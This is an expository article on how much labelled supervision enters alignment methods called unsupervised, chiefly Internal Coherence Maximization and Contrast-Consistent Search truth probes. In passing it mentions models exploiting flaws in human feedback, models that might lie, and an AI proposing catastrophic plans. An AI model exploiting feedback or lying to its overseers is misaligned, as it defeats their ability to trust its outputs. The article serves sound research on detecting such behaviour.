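# How much supervision is hidden inside alignment methods described as unsupervised or label-free

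## What counts as supervision, and where it can enter

Unsupervised alignment methods are techniques for getting a language model to give true, helpful or safe answers without training it on examples whose answers people have marked as right. They include classifiers that look for a sign of truth in a model's internal state, steering directions that come from comparing opposite prompts, and procedures in which a model labels, criticises or rewards its own output. People can still supply information about the desired answer in other ways, such as through the wording of a prompt or the choice of data, and this is called hidden supervision.

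### Labels, models and probes

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers train it further to turn it into an assistant, and they have mostly used labels to do this. A label is the answer that a person or answer key gives as correct for one example. For the claim "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the label is "true". During training, an algorithm computes the loss, a number that grows with the mismatch between the model's output and the label, and adjusts the model to reduce it.

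Much of what people want from an assistant has no answer key. In those cases, people compare two responses and mark the better one, which is also a label. Developers train a reward model on thousands of these labels to score responses, then use its scores to train another model.

Activations are the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer while reading a text. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from these activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and classifies the text by whether the total is high or low. Researchers usually find a truth probe's weights by fitting it to statements whose truth someone already knows, so an ordinary truth probe needs labels too.

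Researchers want to do without labels because people cannot reliably judge work beyond their own ability. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) point out that models can copy the mistakes in human demonstrations and exploit the flaws in human feedback. They had five annotators read pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and the annotators correctly picked the man's about 60% of the time. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that a model finds mutually predictable and logically consistent, reached 80%. This was as good as using the correct labels and well above the result from using the annotators' labels. ICM is a form of unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model to use what it already knows on a task without giving it right answers for that task.

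Wen and colleagues could report 80% on the blog test only because the dataset included the bloggers' self-reported gender. Researchers can measure success only where somebody has the answers, so in nearly every experiment the people developing the method have easy access to the labels.

### Three claims under one word

"Unsupervised" can mean at least three things, and a method may satisfy one of them without the others.

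- Label-free training: no label enters the loss.
- Label-free development: no label enters any decision about the method, including its settings, its prompts, the moment to stop training and the version to publish.
- No specified target: nobody tells the method, in labels or in words, which property it should find.

Most papers show that their training used no labels, and some check this carefully. Wen and colleagues thought their results looked too good, so they copied the dataset into a new file without the labels and ran the algorithm again. This rules out labels leaking into the loss, but no check on the final run can rule out that someone had earlier chosen a prompt or a parameter because it scored well.

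The demand for no specified target is different, and it is doubtful that an alignment method should try to meet it. In *Is 'Unsupervised Learning' a Misconceived Term?*, Odaibo (2019) observes that a clustering algorithm may sort pictures into groups, but a person still has to name the groups "cats" or "dogs". Odaibo concludes that no learning algorithm is truly unsupervised. Used that way, the word no longer distinguishes one algorithm from another, but the point about naming holds, and an experiment by Wen and colleagues supports it. They built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one containing the word "sun", and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the preference for "sun" was neither in the instructions nor part of the model's existing idea of a good poem.

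When the same group trained a chat assistant, they supplied the target in one sentence, "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B", and let the model label 5,000 pairs. This is reasonable, since somebody has to say what is wanted. But it limits what the method can do about unknown failures, meaning bad behaviours that no one had in mind when making the method, its prompts or its tests, because nobody can write a sentence that names them.

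### The entry points

An entry point is a step at which human information about the answer can enter. In roughly the order in which a project reaches them, they are:

1. The model's earlier training. Web text is full of people explaining what is true and why, and a chat model has seen labels and preferences as well. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, ask where the "supervision" in methods like ICM comes from, and answer that it is already in the pretrained model. They regard the search for coherent labels as unsupervised and the full pipeline as semi-supervised.
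2. Choice and filtering of inputs. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, filtered GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, so that every question had one correct and one incorrect solution. No label enters the loss that way, but only someone with the answer key can build such a set.
3. Class balance. Benchmarks tend to hold about as many true items as false ones. Somebody screening code for malice, to take an example from Canavan and colleagues, will have mostly harmless code and won't know the proportion.
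4. Prompt wording. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, found that the prompts in the published ICM code ended in a stray space. The space made the model likely to continue with a number instead of a word, and removing it raised accuracy.
5. Logical constraints. A rule such as "two different answers to one question cannot both be true" comes from a person who knows how the task works. For one benchmark, TruthfulQA, the rule that Wen and colleagues used draws on the answer key itself.
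6. Sign, layer and other hyperparameters (settings that the experimenter fixes before training). A truth probe trained without labels finds an axis but not which end of it means "true". Canavan and colleagues take the end with the higher AUROC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. They read activations at the layer where one such probe did best on GSM8K. Both steps consult labels.
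7. Early stopping. If accuracy climbs and then falls during a run, only labels show where the peak was. Shrivastava and colleagues declined to report peak scores for ICM for that reason.
8. Selection of which results to report. A team that tries many datasets, models and random seeds and publishes the ones that worked has used labels to choose them.

An opportunity for supervision to enter a method doesn't prove that it did. A researcher may choose a middle layer out of habit, without ever looking at a score. But that default may come from an earlier paper that tuned it on the same benchmark.

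### How much a choice can carry

Suppose a team trains truth probes without labels and then has to choose among 2 possible signs, 32 layers and 9 prompt wordings, or 2 × 32 × 9 = 576 versions. The team scores all of them on labelled examples and keeps the most accurate. The labels affect the final probe only through this choice, so they contribute at most log₂ 576 ≈ 9.2 bits: 1 for the sign, 5 for the layer and about 3.2 for the prompt. By comparison, a training set of 1,000 evenly split true-or-false labels can hold 1,000 bits.

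Nine bits are far too few to memorise the answers, so the team has not added a hidden training set. The effect of luck is also small. If the team chooses and reports on the same 1,000 examples, chance inflates the winner's accuracy by at most about 5.6 percentage points on average (the bound is √(ln 576 / 2,000)), and reporting on a fresh test set removes this inflation.

Testing on fresh data does not remove the real advantage of having chosen well, which can be large. A probe that is right 90% of the time with one sign is right 10% of the time with the other, so the choice of sign, a single bit, changes its accuracy by 80 percentage points. Someone who applies the method where no labels exist gets whichever of the 576 versions they happen to pick, and the published figure, which is for the best version, does not describe it.

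The bound also holds only if the team writes down all 576 versions before looking at any labels. If someone reads the errors and writes a tenth prompt to fix them, the list itself carries information from the labels, and its length no longer accounts for that information.

Counting bits cannot measure how much supervision the choice of dataset provides. Choosing arithmetic problems over politicians' statements takes one bit, yet it may determine whether a label-free method finds truth or party allegiance. A full description of the dataset would take millions of bits, nearly all of them irrelevant to the target. A dataset helps largely by lacking patterns that compete with the target, and counting options does not measure that. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test sets are convenient in this way. When they built sets without these conveniences, none of the techniques they tried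 performed reliably well.

### Three earlier fields with the same problem

Disentanglement researchers found labels in unsupervised work before alignment researchers did. Their field tries to learn, from unlabelled images, a short list of numbers, each tracking one cause of variation, such as an object's shape, colour or position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that this is impossible without further assumptions, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

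Their theorem assumes two or more causes z = (z₁, …, z_d) that vary independently. It shows that for infinitely many one-to-one functions f, f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, yet every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. For two independent standard Gaussians, a rotation by 45 degrees is such a function. It turns z₁ and z₂ into (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are also independent standard Gaussians, but each depends on both original causes. The same images can occur equally often whether the causes are z or f(z), so a method that uses only images cannot determine which set is the true one. A representation that separates the causes in one set will mix those in the other.

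The theorem covers arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure that the right assumptions could exploit. To test this in practice, they trained more than 12,000 models: six methods with six settings each, on seven data sets, with 50 random seeds. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Some models were good, but label-free scores such as reconstruction error showed no clear relation to disentanglement, so they gave little help in finding those models. Settings that had worked on one labelled data set also helped little on others. They matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials on the same data set and measure with a new seed, in 59.3% on a different data set, and in 54.9% when the measure changed too. Locatello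 and colleagues called unsupervised model selection an unsolved problem and asked the field to be explicit about implicit supervision.

However, Locatello (2021) reports in a later thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, that labels for 0.01% to 0.5% of the data were enough to train and identify disentangled models on all seven data sets.

An unsupervised constituency parser learns to divide sentences into nested phrases from raw text alone. In *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020) noted that many recent parsers of this kind openly used 1,700 hand-parsed *Wall Street Journal* sentences to set hyperparameters or decide when to stop training. They retuned four such parsers with fewer labelled sentences or none, and trained an ordinary supervised parser on the same labelled sentences. The scores below are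 F1, which combines the share of proposed phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser finds.

| Parser | 0 labelled sentences | 15 | 55 | 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ON-LSTM | 39.0 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 52.0 |
| DIORA | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| PRPN | 42.4 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 44.9 |
| Compound PCFG | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Supervised parser | none | 42.1 | 55.5 | 81.2 |
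| Supervised parser with data augmentation and self-training | none | 53.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 |

Tuning on fifteen labelled sentences raises ON-LSTM's score by 12.5 points and moves it from last place among the unsupervised parsers to first. Another 1,685 sentences add half a point. We would expect this pattern if the labels are used only to choose among a limited set of configurations, since a small sample is enough to identify a much better one. Compound PCFG gains nothing, so the benefit depends on the method. Training on all 1,700 labelled sentences would work far better than using them for tuning. Shi and colleagues allow that the unsupervised parses may be good but conflict with the annotators' conventions. If so, part of the gain from tuning comes from matching those conventions.

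The third field, few-shot learning, is the closest to current alignment work. A language model gets a handful of labelled examples for a new task, often as worked examples in its prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that researchers had been choosing prompts using large labelled sets that they did not count among the "few" examples. They tested nine models on 41 kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces. For each kind, they used only five labelled examples to choose among about 12 prompts, a choice that takes about 3.6 bits to specify. They tried two standard selection criteria, cross-validation, which scores each example using the others, and minimum description length, which scores each example using those before it. Prompts chosen by either criterion fell 5 to 7 points short of the best prompt and closed only 20% to 40% of the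 gap between an average prompt and the best. In about 27% of cases, the selection reduced accuracy by some 13% compared with an average prompt.

Perez and colleagues then tested ADAPET, at the time the leading few-shot method on the SuperGLUE language benchmark, without the validation labels used to choose two of its settings. One setting was which of four training checkpoints to keep, and the other was which of four fractions of words to mask, so choosing among the 16 combinations takes 4 bits of information. The best combination averaged 77.2, a random one 73.9 and the worst 69.4. Cross-validation on the 32 available examples gave 73.0, slightly worse than picking at random, and ADAPET's lead over two older methods disappeared. They also read the public code of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that its "zero-shot" accuracy on ImageNet images came after extensive tuning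 of prompts and label names on ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples. CLIP's developers put the gain from tuning the prompts alone at 5%.

### What tuning practice researchers now recommend

Shi and colleagues proposed two protocols, and later advice mostly elaborates on one or the other. In the first, a team tunes its method using criteria that need no labels. In the second, it uses as few labels as possible, reports how many, and compares its method with a supervised one trained on those same labels. Perez and colleagues also recommend that teams list every prompt and setting they considered, count validation examples as part of the training data, report how many times they evaluated the method on the test set, and avoid using settings that someone else tuned on the same benchmark.

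Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, tune image classifiers without labels because they treat tuning on a held-out labelled set as data leakage. They compute seven statistics for each configuration on an unlabelled validation set, rank the configurations by each statistic, and keep the one with the best average rank. They combine several statistics because earlier work had found no single one reliable. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler rule for probes that estimate a model's confidence. It chooses the settings under which the probe's predictions vary most, since a probe that always gives the same prediction can't distinguish between inputs. All such rules assume that the statistic rises and falls with accuracy, as *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) states openly.

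Choosing among methods without labels often fails to find the best one. *AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write image-classification programs for six datasets, each with two amounts of labelled data. The best agent-written program beat the best human-designed one in 8 of 12 settings when the test labels were used to pick it. Picking by a label-free score instead lost between 2 and 24 points. Among the human-designed methods, picking by average rank lost between 2 and 43. Using a small labelled validation set was also unreliable, and lost 47 points in one case. Lin and colleagues also tried using half of the training labels for selection, which gained around 20 points or more on a retinal-disease dataset and up to 15 on a driving dataset, but lost accuracy on the other four, usually less than 8 points. They expect the gap between the best program and the selected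 one to widen as agents produce more candidates.

Where label-free scores fail, using a few declared labels for selection seems better. But the tasks that motivate unsupervised alignment are the ones where nobody can supply trustworthy labels. A team working on such a task can rely on a label-free statistic or reuse settings from an easier task with known answers. The disentanglement study tried reusing settings in this way, and on a new data set the approach did little better than chance.

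## Contrast-Consistent Search: a truth probe trained without labels

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) trains a truth probe without labels, using the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* because a model can pick up errors from human text and ratings. If its activations still carry information about whether a statement is true, a probe could read that information.

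### How the method works

CCS starts from questions with two mutually exclusive answers, such as "Are cats mammals?" The experimenter turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer. For this example, x⁺ is "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ is "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two is true, and the experimenter doesn't need to know which. The answers can also be "positive" and "negative" for a film review, or "choice 1" and "choice 2" for a question with two listed options.

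The model reads both texts, and the experimenter records its activations at the last token, which is the word or piece of a word at the end of the text. Call these vectors φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). They differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The difference in wording is a nuisance. A probe that detected only the word "Yes" would obey the rule of logic perfectly, since exactly one text in every pair ends that way. CCS therefore subtracts from each vector the average for its own kind:

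φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean over all the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ is the mean over all the "No" texts. This step, called mean normalization, removes whatever the word "Yes" adds to every vector in its group.

The probe then converts each vector into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b)

The vector θ holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

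L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is low when the two probabilities add up to about 1, and the confidence loss is low when at least one of them is close to 0. If the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2, the consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. Training needs both losses because a useless probe can minimize either one alone. Giving 0.5 to every text makes the consistency loss 0 but the confidence loss 0.25, while giving 0 to every text makes the confidence loss 0 but the consistency loss 1. Burns and colleagues train the probe from ten random starting points and keep the run with the lowest total loss, which requires no labels.

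To answer a question, CCS averages the two estimates that the answer is "Yes":

p̃ = ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

A probe output above 0.5 is meant to indicate "Yes", but training cannot ensure this, so somebody has to specify whether high or low values mean "Yes". A probe that gives every true text 0.9 and every false text 0.1 has exactly the same loss as one with those values swapped.

### The results in 2022

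Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, which covered reviews, news topics, story endings, common sense and several kinds of question answering. They compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, in which the experimenter asks the model the question and takes the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. Models often favor one answer regardless of the question, so the researchers calibrated this baseline by moving the threshold until it gave each answer half the time. They used an ordinary probe trained on labels as the upper limit for CCS. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

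| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average accuracy (%) | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

These models are small and old by now, and an accuracy of 71% was never enough to rely on. The result mattered because it showed that a probe trained without labels could be more accurate than the model's own answers. T5 accounts for more than half of the average lead of 4 points, and the lead across the other four models is just under 2 points. The accuracy of CCS also varied less across prompts, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, against 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

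A second experiment was closer to the motivation for CCS. Burns and colleagues placed absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, to see whether the model would go on answering falsely. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues point out that correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, which weakens this evidence because the odd prefix may simply have confused the model. They did not test CCS on a model that was lying, because they knew of no suitable setup.

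CCS also transferred between tasks. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. This is evidence against the idea that CCS merely learns which answer is more common in a particular dataset. However, Burns and colleagues normalized each new dataset with its own means, so even a transferred probe needs a batch of similar questions before it can answer one.

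### Where people's information entered

Burns and colleagues made many of the paper's decisions without labels. They read the last layer by default, and for encoder-decoder models they used the half with the lower CCS loss. They chose the learning rate because it reliably gave a low loss. They averaged results over about nine prompts per dataset instead of reporting the best one. But labels, or people who knew the labels, contributed at five other points.

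The first is class balance. Burns and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest) so that the two answers were equally common, which requires the answer key. Calibrated zero-shot benefits from the same knowledge because it forces an even split of answers, and calibration raised the baseline's accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. The comparison is therefore fair on this point, but neither method's accuracy was measured on data whose class balance was unknown.

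Burns and colleagues also used labels to construct the questions. CCS needs two options, but AG News sorts articles into four topics and DBpedia sorts entries into fourteen. For each example, they offered the correct topic and a random wrong one. If they had drawn two topics at random, the correct one would have been included only half the time for AG News and one time in seven for DBpedia. In the other cases, both texts in the pair would be false, which breaks the loss's assumption that exactly one is true. They could have avoided using labels by asking about one topic at a time, as in "Is this article about sport?", but then most of the answers would be "No" and the data would no longer be balanced.

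The prompts specified what the model should judge, such as the sentiment of a review, the topic of an article, or whether one sentence implies another. Most came from a public collection that other researchers had written for training T0. Any method needs its task specified in this way. In a side experiment on how few contrast pairs CCS can learn from, however, Burns and colleagues trained on the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which can only be identified with labels.

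The models had also been trained on labels. UnifiedQA's developers had trained it on labelled question-answering datasets, including BoolQ, which is one of the ten test sets. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs that people had marked as implying or contradicting each other. These two models needed the fine-tuning to give zero-shot answers, and the same versions were used for CCS to keep the comparison simple. CCS did not always need it. On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy with a DeBERTa that had not been fine-tuned on MNLI, against about 94% with the fine-tuned one.

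That is a single easy dataset, and CCS did less well on GPT-J, the clearest base model of the group, where it reached 61.7% compared with 78.1% for a labelled probe. In the post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger found that adding a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much worse on GPT-J when it read the last layer, but did not affect a labelled probe. Reading eight layers earlier largely solved this. A team would need labels to notice the problem and move to an earlier layer, unless it already knew about it.

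The last of the five is the sign, which determines whether a high probe output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues scored each probe on the test set under both readings and reported the higher accuracy.

### Setting the sign without labels

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues describe how logic could also determine which of the probe's two groups contains the true sentences. Suppose CCS puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "22 + 59 = 237" in the other. One is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false sentence, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. If the experimenter runs many such compound sentences through the probe, the group in which the "and" sentences are placed must be the false one. Burns and colleagues offered this as possible in principle and did not use it for their results.

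For this to work, the model must represent the truth of compound sentences along the same direction as that of simple ones. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, later used conjunctions to try to make CCS "fully unsupervised". *CCS on Compound Sentences* ran about 500 evaluations and found that, on Llama 2 70B, probes trained on simple sentences were unlikely to work on compound ones, and vice versa. Llama 3 70B showed some transfer. Better models may overcome this limit, but a sign that depends on transfer is least certain on the models where the probe itself is unreliable.

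In practice, researchers still tend to use labels, as Canavan and colleagues did. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements in generated text, includes a CCS probe that uses training labels only to determine which end of its score indicates truth.

If the probe is good, a few labelled examples are usually enough to choose its sign: someone checks it against known answers and reverses it if it gets most of them wrong. With a probe that is right 90% of the time, five known answers give the correct sign in about 99% of cases. With a probe that is right 61.7% of the time, as CCS is on GPT-J, five answers give the correct sign in only about 71% of cases, and reaching 95% takes nearly fifty. The known answers must also come from the kind of question on which the probe will be used, which is an obstacle where people cannot judge the answers.

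### Untrained probes

CCS leaves the sign of its direction undetermined, so a 50% baseline is misleading. Roger measured the accuracy of CCS's random starting directions in the same way, without any training. Their accuracy averaged about 75% on some easy datasets. Roger tested UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reaches at least 90% accuracy.

A random direction is as likely as its opposite, and if one is right 75% of the time, the other is right 25% of the time, so their average accuracy is 50%. But if the experimenter may reverse any probe that scores below 50%, the 25% probes become 75% probes, and the average rises to 75%. In general, these reversals raise the average accuracy of random probes to 50% plus the average distance of their original accuracies from 50%.

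Luck explains very little of the gap between 50% and 75%. On a test set of 400 examples, the usual size in the original paper, guessing at random and then keeping either the guesses or their inverse, whichever scored higher, would average about 52%. Random directions can only reach 75% if the normalized activations differ strongly along truth, or along something correlated with it, so that almost any direction picks up some of that difference. The contrast pairs and the normalization therefore account for much of the probe's accuracy before training begins.

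In the comments on the post, Burns agreed that future work should compare against random probes, and took the result as further evidence that truth is salient (strongly present in the activations compared with other features). Burns found the result unsurprising for the easiest datasets and for UnifiedQA, whose instruction training should make truth especially prominent, but doubted that it would hold for most models and datasets. Going from 75% to 95% also cuts errors to a fifth, which is still a large improvement. This seems right, and it supports both readings. CCS does learn something on these datasets, but part of what it finds is easy to find because people had trained the model on labelled questions.

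Roger and Burns also disagreed about how much information it would take to single out one probe. Roger ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. After twenty rounds, accuracy had fallen only slightly. Roger concluded that it would take at least 20 more bits to pick out a model's beliefs, if it has any. Burns replied that twenty directions that sort statements into the same two groups are equivalent for practical purposes, since the answers are what matter. If so, the missing bits make no difference on familiar questions. They matter when the directions start to give different answers, and the tests included no questions chosen to make that happen.

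### How much the logical loss contributes

CCS combines two ideas, the contrast pairs and the loss that encodes logic. Keeping the pairs and dropping the loss shows how much each contributes. Burns and colleagues did this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They applied it to the differences φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) and classified each question by which side of zero its difference fell on along that direction. This averaged 70.1% accuracy. A second alternative, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clumps, averaged 70.2%. Both reach about 98.5% of the accuracy of CCS, or about 95% of its margin over guessing.

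This shouldn't be too surprising, because variance rewards much the same properties as the CCS loss. Write X and Y for the scores of the two texts in a pair along some direction. Both have mean zero after normalization, so

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term is large when X and Y have opposite signs, which is consistency. A direction with high variance in the pair differences therefore tends to score well on the CCS objective too, without any explicit appeal to logic.

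Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately on Llama-2-7b. On film reviews, CCS was 87% accurate with the full loss, 81% with only the confidence loss, and 60% with only the consistency loss. On Amazon reviews the figures were 93%, 94% and 67%. So the consistency loss, which encodes the rule about negation, contributes less than the confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues had added to rule out a useless solution. Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. They argue that this helps because the feature that differs within contrast pairs is often among the most variable ones, given how people construct the pairs.

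The equivalence with PCA depends on where one reads the activations. When Schouten and Bloem read them at the answer word, as Burns and colleagues had, PCA and CCS were practically tied on the datasets where CCS works well. When they read them at the full stop after it, PCA dropped to 51% on statements about cities, 53% on Amazon reviews and 56% on numerical comparisons, while CCS stayed at 98%, 93% and 92%. At the full stop, something else evidently varies more than truth does, and consistency helps to exclude it. The logical loss therefore does contribute, but reading at the answer word made it nearly redundant in the original setting.

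Schouten and Bloem also propose a version that looks for directions along which the pairs are consistent relative to how much they vary. It performs about as well as CCS and has an exact solution, which removes the need to choose among random starting points. That choice is a real problem for ordinary CCS on harder data. On one entailment dataset, it averaged 71% at the answer word over 30 seeds, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Schouten and Bloem attribute such cases to datasets whose pairs do not isolate a single feature. No loss can fully make up for that, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss equally well.

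### Why the answers have to be balanced

Mean normalization removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", but it works as intended only if each answer is correct half the time. Contrast pairs don't guarantee this, because each pair contains one true text however often "Yes" is the right answer.

Suppose the model's activations contain one direction for truth, with true texts at +1 and false texts at −1, and let p be the share of questions whose answer is "Yes". A "Yes" text is then true with probability p, so the "Yes" texts average p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 along this direction. The "No" texts average 1 − 2p. Normalization subtracts these averages, and the pair difference φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) becomes:

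- for a question whose answer is "Yes": [1 − (2p − 1)] − [−1 − (1 − 2p)] = 4(1 − p)
- for a question whose answer is "No": [−1 − (2p − 1)] − [1 − (1 − 2p)] = −4p

These differences average zero, and their variance is

p·16(1 − p)² + (1 − p)·16p² = 16p(1 − p)

| Share of "Yes" answers | Difference when "Yes" is right | Difference when "No" is right | Variance along truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 4.00 |
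| 0.80 | 0.80 | −3.20 | 2.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | −3.60 | 1.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | −3.96 | 0.16 |

The model represents truth exactly as strongly in the last row as in the first, but after normalization the signal's variance is one twenty-fifth as large. This harms the probe in two ways. First, other features can now have more variance than truth. For example, an irrelevant feature that differs within pairs by +1 or −1 equally often, half as strong as truth in balanced data, has a variance of 1 whatever p is. PCA's top component will track truth until about 93% of the answers are "Yes", and the irrelevant feature from then on.

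Even a probe that has found the truth direction becomes unreliable, because the common answer is now almost on the dividing line. At p = 0.99, a question whose answer is "Yes" lies 0.04 from zero. Activations vary between texts, so any true statement that the model represents slightly more weakly than average will land on the wrong side. If every answer is "Yes", the true and false texts both centre on zero, and the probe does no better than guessing.

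Skipping the normalization does not help, because the difference in wording would then dominate. The activations alone are also not enough to correct the normalization. The gap between the two group means, μ⁺ − μ⁻, is the effect of the wording plus 2(2p − 1) along the truth direction, and separating the two requires labels. Subtracting the gap is harmless only when p = 0.5, because truth then contributes nothing to it.

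The post *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* makes this argument and tests it on some of the original models and datasets, removing examples of one answer to create an imbalance. On IMDB film reviews, both accuracy and AUROC fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, a set of entailment questions, the decline was milder, becoming considerable at 10/90. In the idealised calculation above, those splits leave 64% and 36% of the variance. CCS was surprisingly robust to imbalance on some datasets, and how much it tolerates presumably depends on what else varies in the data. Canavan and colleagues re-examined class imbalance in 2026 with a wider range of methods.

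The post's example of a case that matters is asking "Is this plan catastrophic to humanity?" about many plans proposed by an AI system. Hopefully, nearly every answer is "No". Balancing such a set would require finding as many catastrophic plans as harmless ones, and anyone who could do that would not need the probe. The calibrated zero-shot baseline would do no better. It must call half of the plans catastrophic, so if 99 of 100 are harmless, it can be right about at most 51.

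### CCS on harmful and safe statements

Researchers have since applied CCS to questions closer to alignment. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) examines whether a model internally separates harmful statements from safe ones, even when its output looks harmless. The paper applies a version of CCS called Polarity-Aware CCS to 16 models of up to 9 billion parameters.

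Each item in their data is a matched pair, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They append "Yes" and "No" to both statements, which gives four texts, and train an ordinary CCS probe on them. Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the probe's scores on the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for the same scores on the harmful one. A consistent model that accepts the safe statement should reject the harmful one, so s⁺ should be close to h⁻, and s⁻ close to h⁺. Two new measures test this:

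Polar Consistency = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] · sign(s⁺ − h⁺) · sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

Contradiction Index = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

Polar Consistency is a small positive number when the scores mirror each other, and negative when the model's preference between the two statements depends on whether "Yes" or "No" follows. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this replacement shifted the two measures by 0.274 and 0.322, whereas switching between negated and reworded pairs shifted them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The measures therefore respond to the meaning of a negation, not just to the form of the sentence.

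Sadiekh and colleagues write that their approach works "without any supervision". In a talk on the paper, a co-author called it "completely unsupervised" just after explaining that the team picks a concept and comes up with safe and harmful statements for it. The claim is true of the training, because the CCS loss uses no labels. But people had to supply 622 matched pairs for one dataset and 1,250 statements for a second, which uses only negation. They had to decide in every case which statement was harmful, and the extended version of the paper (2025) shows that each statement is labelled 0 for harmful or 1 for safe. The matching also guarantees equal numbers of harmful and safe statements.

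After training, Sadiekh and colleagues use the labels to compute how accurately the probe separates safe from harmful statements, and to restrict the comparison of their measures to models that reach at least 62.5% accuracy in at least one layer. This cut-off matters because only 52.4% of layers in the larger models, and 19% in the smaller ones, reach it. Someone without labels could not apply it, and according to the extended version, the new measures can mislead unless they are read together with accuracy.

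The two measures themselves need less supervision. Someone must match each safe statement with a harmful one but need not say which is which, because swapping the two leaves both formulas unchanged. For the same reason, the measures cannot distinguish a model that favours the safe statements from one that favours the harmful ones without a label. In an illustration by Sadiekh and colleagues, a safe-leaning model scores 0.001 and 0.17 on the two measures, and a harm-leaning one scores 0.003 and 0.20.

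It is also unclear whether the probe detects falsehood or harm. CCS looks for whatever separates right answers from wrong ones, but here it is used to separate safe answers from harmful ones. For many of the stereotypes in the data, the harmful statement is also false, so either kind of probe would classify it the same way. A working recipe for a poison, however, is harmful and true. Nobody could tell which distinction the probe had found unless the pairs included such cases, and someone would have to think of them and write them.

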